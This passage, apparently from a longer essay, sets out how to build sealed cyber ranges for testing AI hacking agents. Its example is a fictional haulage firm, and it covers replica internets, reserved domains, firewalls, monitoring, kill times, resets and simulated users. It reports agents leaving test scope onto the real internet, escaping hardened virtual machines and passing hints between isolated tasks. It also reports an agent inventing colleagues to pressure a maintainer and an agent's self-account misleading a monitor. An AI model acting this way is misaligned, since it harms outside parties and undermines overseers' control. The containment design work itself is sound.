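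But a complete air gap is impractical for many testers. The model that issues the agent's commands usually runs in its developer's data centre, so an outside tester must stay connected to the model unless the developer hands it over or hosts the range itself. This is why Anthropic allows a connection to the model and nothing else. Anthropic also accommodates Lahav's position, in that if an evaluation needs the internet, it will work with the partner to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

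That seems the right default on present evidence. Testers could measure part of what is in dispute by logging every request a sealed agent makes for something the range doesn't have. If 30 of 100 runs failed and only 5 of those contained such a request, the lack of a connection would probably explain few of the failures. The estimate would be rough, because an agent told to stay offline may never make one of these requests.

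### A local copy of what an attacker needs

A replica internet can supply much of what Lahav wants. At Tarnbeck, the 20-host haulage company, the white team would list the reasons an attacker might leave the network and provide what the attacker would need in each case inside the range.

| What the agent tries to do | What happens in the range |
|---|---|
| Install a package on the build server | A local copy of the repository supplies it |
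| Publish a package of its own | The local repository accepts it, and the build server may install it |
| Download a common hacking tool | A server inside the range offers it |
| Read the manual for the wiki software | A copied website has it |
| Look up a page that nobody copied | The replica reports that the site doesn't exist, and a log records the request |
| Set up a server to control infected machines | The white team provides spare machines for this |

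The second row addresses the PyPI incident. In the range, uploading a malicious package would be a legitimate attack on the build server, and the testers could see whether it worked.

The copying can take weeks, and the repository has to hold each package and its dependencies. Freezing the copy on one date makes runs repeatable, but the software slowly falls behind what a real company would use. The white team can use the log of failed requests to decide what to add next, which is roughly how researchers refined the rules for the GQ malware farm.

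A reliable outer barrier is more important for a replica internet than for an empty network, because an agent that escapes a convincing replica may mistake the real internet for another copy.

AISI kept Zero Energy offline, and OpenAI has built its offline world. Anthropic's rules for partners require isolation but not a replica, so a partner could comply by disconnecting the network cable and leaving Tarnbeck's build server broken. That would be safe, but it would prove Lahav's point about realism.

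### Names that belong to nobody else

Both Irregular and the organisers of the 2008 iCTF contest invented companies that turned out to exist. Irregular checked its chosen name but missed the real domain, which was obscure. The prompt gave the target's internal addresses. The models stayed at those addresses in most runs but went to the real site in a handful. One model also went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

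Tarnbeck's white team could avoid the problem at no cost by giving its hosts private addresses and using the ending ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. However, the name "tarnbeck.test" will reveal the test to an agent that sees it, which may change how the agent behaves. The team could instead register an ordinary domain for the company and keep it unused. That costs little and looks more natural, but it doesn't protect the owners of similar names.

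Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the range is built. This is worthwhile but only reduces the risk, since a check can miss a match. A missed match would be harmless on a closed network.

The rule can cover only the targets, because the copied websites in a replica internet have to keep their real names for the agent's tools to find them.

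### Scope in the prompt and in the network

Anthropic now requires a written scope, and its experiments suggest that this helps. But the effect of a reminder faded within a few turns, so a written scope isn't enough on its own. A firewall rule stays equally effective however many turns the agent takes.

At Tarnbeck, the prompt would name the 20 hosts and the replica internet, and forbid everything else. A firewall on the physical host, which the agent can't reach, would enforce the same list. It would also protect the scoring server and the white team's machines. Both lists should come from one file, since editing only one later would recreate the mismatch that caused trouble in July. Any credentials the agent receives should expire when the run ends, as the Australian guidance recommends.

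Network rules control which sites an agent can reach much better than they control what it does there. If a range allows access to GitHub so that an agent can download a tool, the agent can also submit a malicious code change and message the person who has to approve it. A gateway could decrypt the traffic and allow only downloads, but someone must then write and maintain rules for each site, and a download request can still carry data out. A sealed range mostly avoids this problem because the agent works with a copy of GitHub and is free to do anything to it.

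AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all adopted stronger network limits.

### Someone with the authority to stop

In a human exercise, the white team can halt play. AISI's staff also did this within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents had already been overstepping for three days. OpenAI's August target was to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. By November, it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its monitoring would automatically end the job if it found a model on the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

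These times measure different stages, and their total matters. An agent that takes 1,800 actions in ten hours takes about 90 in half an hour and at most two in 35 seconds. Stopping an agent quickly is of little use if nobody notices the problem for half an hour, which is why Anthropic's classifier acts before the command runs.

Real incidents are hard to notice because the agent is supposed to be attacking things. Irregular found that existing monitoring tools also flag most of the permitted attacks, and that the real incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of runs and a real incident occurs in 1 run in 10,000. Two batches of 5,000 runs would then produce, on average, 100 false alarms and one real incident, the same problem that the detectors of 1998 had.

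False alarms do less harm here, though, because a tester can end the run and start another, whereas a company's security analyst has to investigate each one. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 50 lost runs would cost about $8,400. The greater danger is that a monitor may stop the most inventive attacks most often, which would bias the results and make the model look weaker than it is. Testers should report stopped runs separately instead of counting them as failures.

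Sealing the range makes the job much easier. At Tarnbeck, every legitimate connection ends at one of the 20 hosts or at the replica internet, so any packet that reaches the outer gateway is a sign that something has gone wrong. The white team can have any such packet stop the run automatically, without judging the agent's intentions. DETER used strict rules on its few outside connections for the same reason. Subtler cases still need a person, who shouldn't rely on the agent's account of itself, because such an account misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

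### Tasks that can be solved

Two of the four Anthropic incidents began when the target became unreachable, and broken tasks are common in AI environments. In a spring review of its training environments, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks and misconfiguration.

Anthropic's rules require partners to confirm beforehand that a challenge is solvable. Attack-and-defence contests went further and checked every service in every round. Tarnbeck's white team could write a script that follows the intended route from the dispatcher's workstation to the customer database, and run it on a spare copy of the range before each batch. During the runs, a checker would log in to each service as an employee every few minutes and pause the run if a service had failed. The script might take an expert a day or two to write, and the team would have to update it whenever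 the range changed.

This wouldn't have worked for Zero Energy, because nobody deliberately built an attack route into it. The builders could check that each service was running, but they couldn't prove in advance that an attack was possible. For such a range, the practical substitute is to let the model give up without penalty, which worked in Anthropic's replays. This could make some models give up too soon, so testers would have to check how often that happens on tasks they know to be solvable.

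### A clean start for every run

A full reset prevents one run from helping or hindering the next. In RAND's retest, one model used progress that another had left on a target. A thorough reset also adds relatively little time to tests of AI agents, because the runs are long. Wiping and rebuilding Tarnbeck takes 40 minutes, which was a heavy burden when each attack lasted an hour but adds only about 4% to a 15-hour run.

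Testers now have more reason to go beyond reverting snapshots between runs. Reverting a snapshot works only if nothing has left the virtual machine, and OpenAI's agents found ways out of hardened ones. They also found ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Testers often run many copies of a range side by side, and a reset between runs can't stop agents in two copies from exchanging hints while both are running. The Johns Hopkins design for the National Cyber Range dealt with this by giving each test its own circuits and controller, but that takes far more hardware than separating tests in software.

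AgentCyberRange already deploys a fresh network for every run. Anthropic's rules for partners don't cover resets, perhaps because they are more about safety than accurate results, but leftover files and passwords can undermine both.

### Employees and opponents

The practices described so far mainly keep a test contained and its results valid. AI testers have made less use of simulated users and active defenders, which make a test more realistic.

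Zero Energy had no users, so an agent there couldn't wait for an administrator to log in, hide among ordinary connections or trick anyone into opening a file. At Tarnbeck, software such as GHOSTS could simulate users on the nine office workstations, and the dispatcher's morning login would leave credentials that an intruder could steal. The Windows machines are already there, so one copy of the range needs little more than the scripts, but a hundred copies need 900 working desktops. For comparing two agents, it is better to have the simulated users follow fixed timelines than to have language models improvise their behavior.

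Simulated people could also show how an agent treats humans. The white team might add an outside programmer who maintains a package on Tarnbeck's local repository and has to approve changes to it. If an agent invented three colleagues to pressure this person, the testers would learn what AISI learned in July, without involving a real maintainer. But an agent may correctly decide that the programmer is a bot, and good behaviour would then be hard to interpret, as in any simulation.

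Some ranges that researchers could use to test agents, including the industrial network that uses GHOSTS, already have simulated users. AISI's ranges have also had no active defenders, but AgentCyberRange and the dynamic cyber ranges of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have included them.

Measuring a defender's effect costs far more than running it. One central agent defended a 30-host network for $1.31, but testers need about 97 runs with the defender and 97 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attacker's success rate from 60% to 40%. At $168 per attack, that costs roughly $33,000. The solvability checker could also deduct points whenever dispatchers couldn't open the delivery schedule, so that the defender wouldn't gain by switching everything off.

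The defender can't also serve as the white team. If the defender spots the agent on the backup server, it should disconnect that machine and let the contest continue. The white team has to end the run if the agent tries to access a real company's systems, whether or not the defender has noticed.

Time may be the main obstacle to adopting these practices, since none is hard to understand and several are cheap. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model, and Lahav cited time pressure when explaining why the isolation controls had not been configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Checks that someone has to remember will be the first ones skipped in a short test. It would help if the software blocked each run until the network test, the solution script and the reset had all succeeded.

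### What does not carry over

Older exercises worked partly because of who took part. Teams in the iCTF contests asked before attacking a real site, and reported a flaw in the simulated bank instead of exploiting it. These players had careers and reputations to protect, and could be prosecuted for breaking into a real company. DEF CON's organisers could ban a team for more than a year. A model has no job to lose, and a ban would fall on the developer. Testers could at least give agents a way to ask about scope, such as an automated referee, but nothing ensures that an agent will ask or accept the answer.

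Organisers of human exercises could also watch them in progress. Locked Shields runs for two days a year, with staff assigned to it for months beforehand. An AI tester that has to finish 5,000 three-hour runs in 60 hours has about 250 under way at any moment. People can't referee that many, so most of the white team has to be software, which can fail in the same way in every run at once. Organisers of human exercises could tolerate a mistake that mattered once in 10,000 attempts, because their exercises never involved that many attempts.

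Human attackers also knew where the game ended. They travelled to the venue or logged in from their offices, saw the cable that connected them to the game network, and went home afterwards. Even a convincing replica bank didn't make them think their own bank was part of the exercise. An agent has only its prompt and the output of its commands to go on, and a good range makes both look real, so the network has to enforce the boundary that human attackers already understood.
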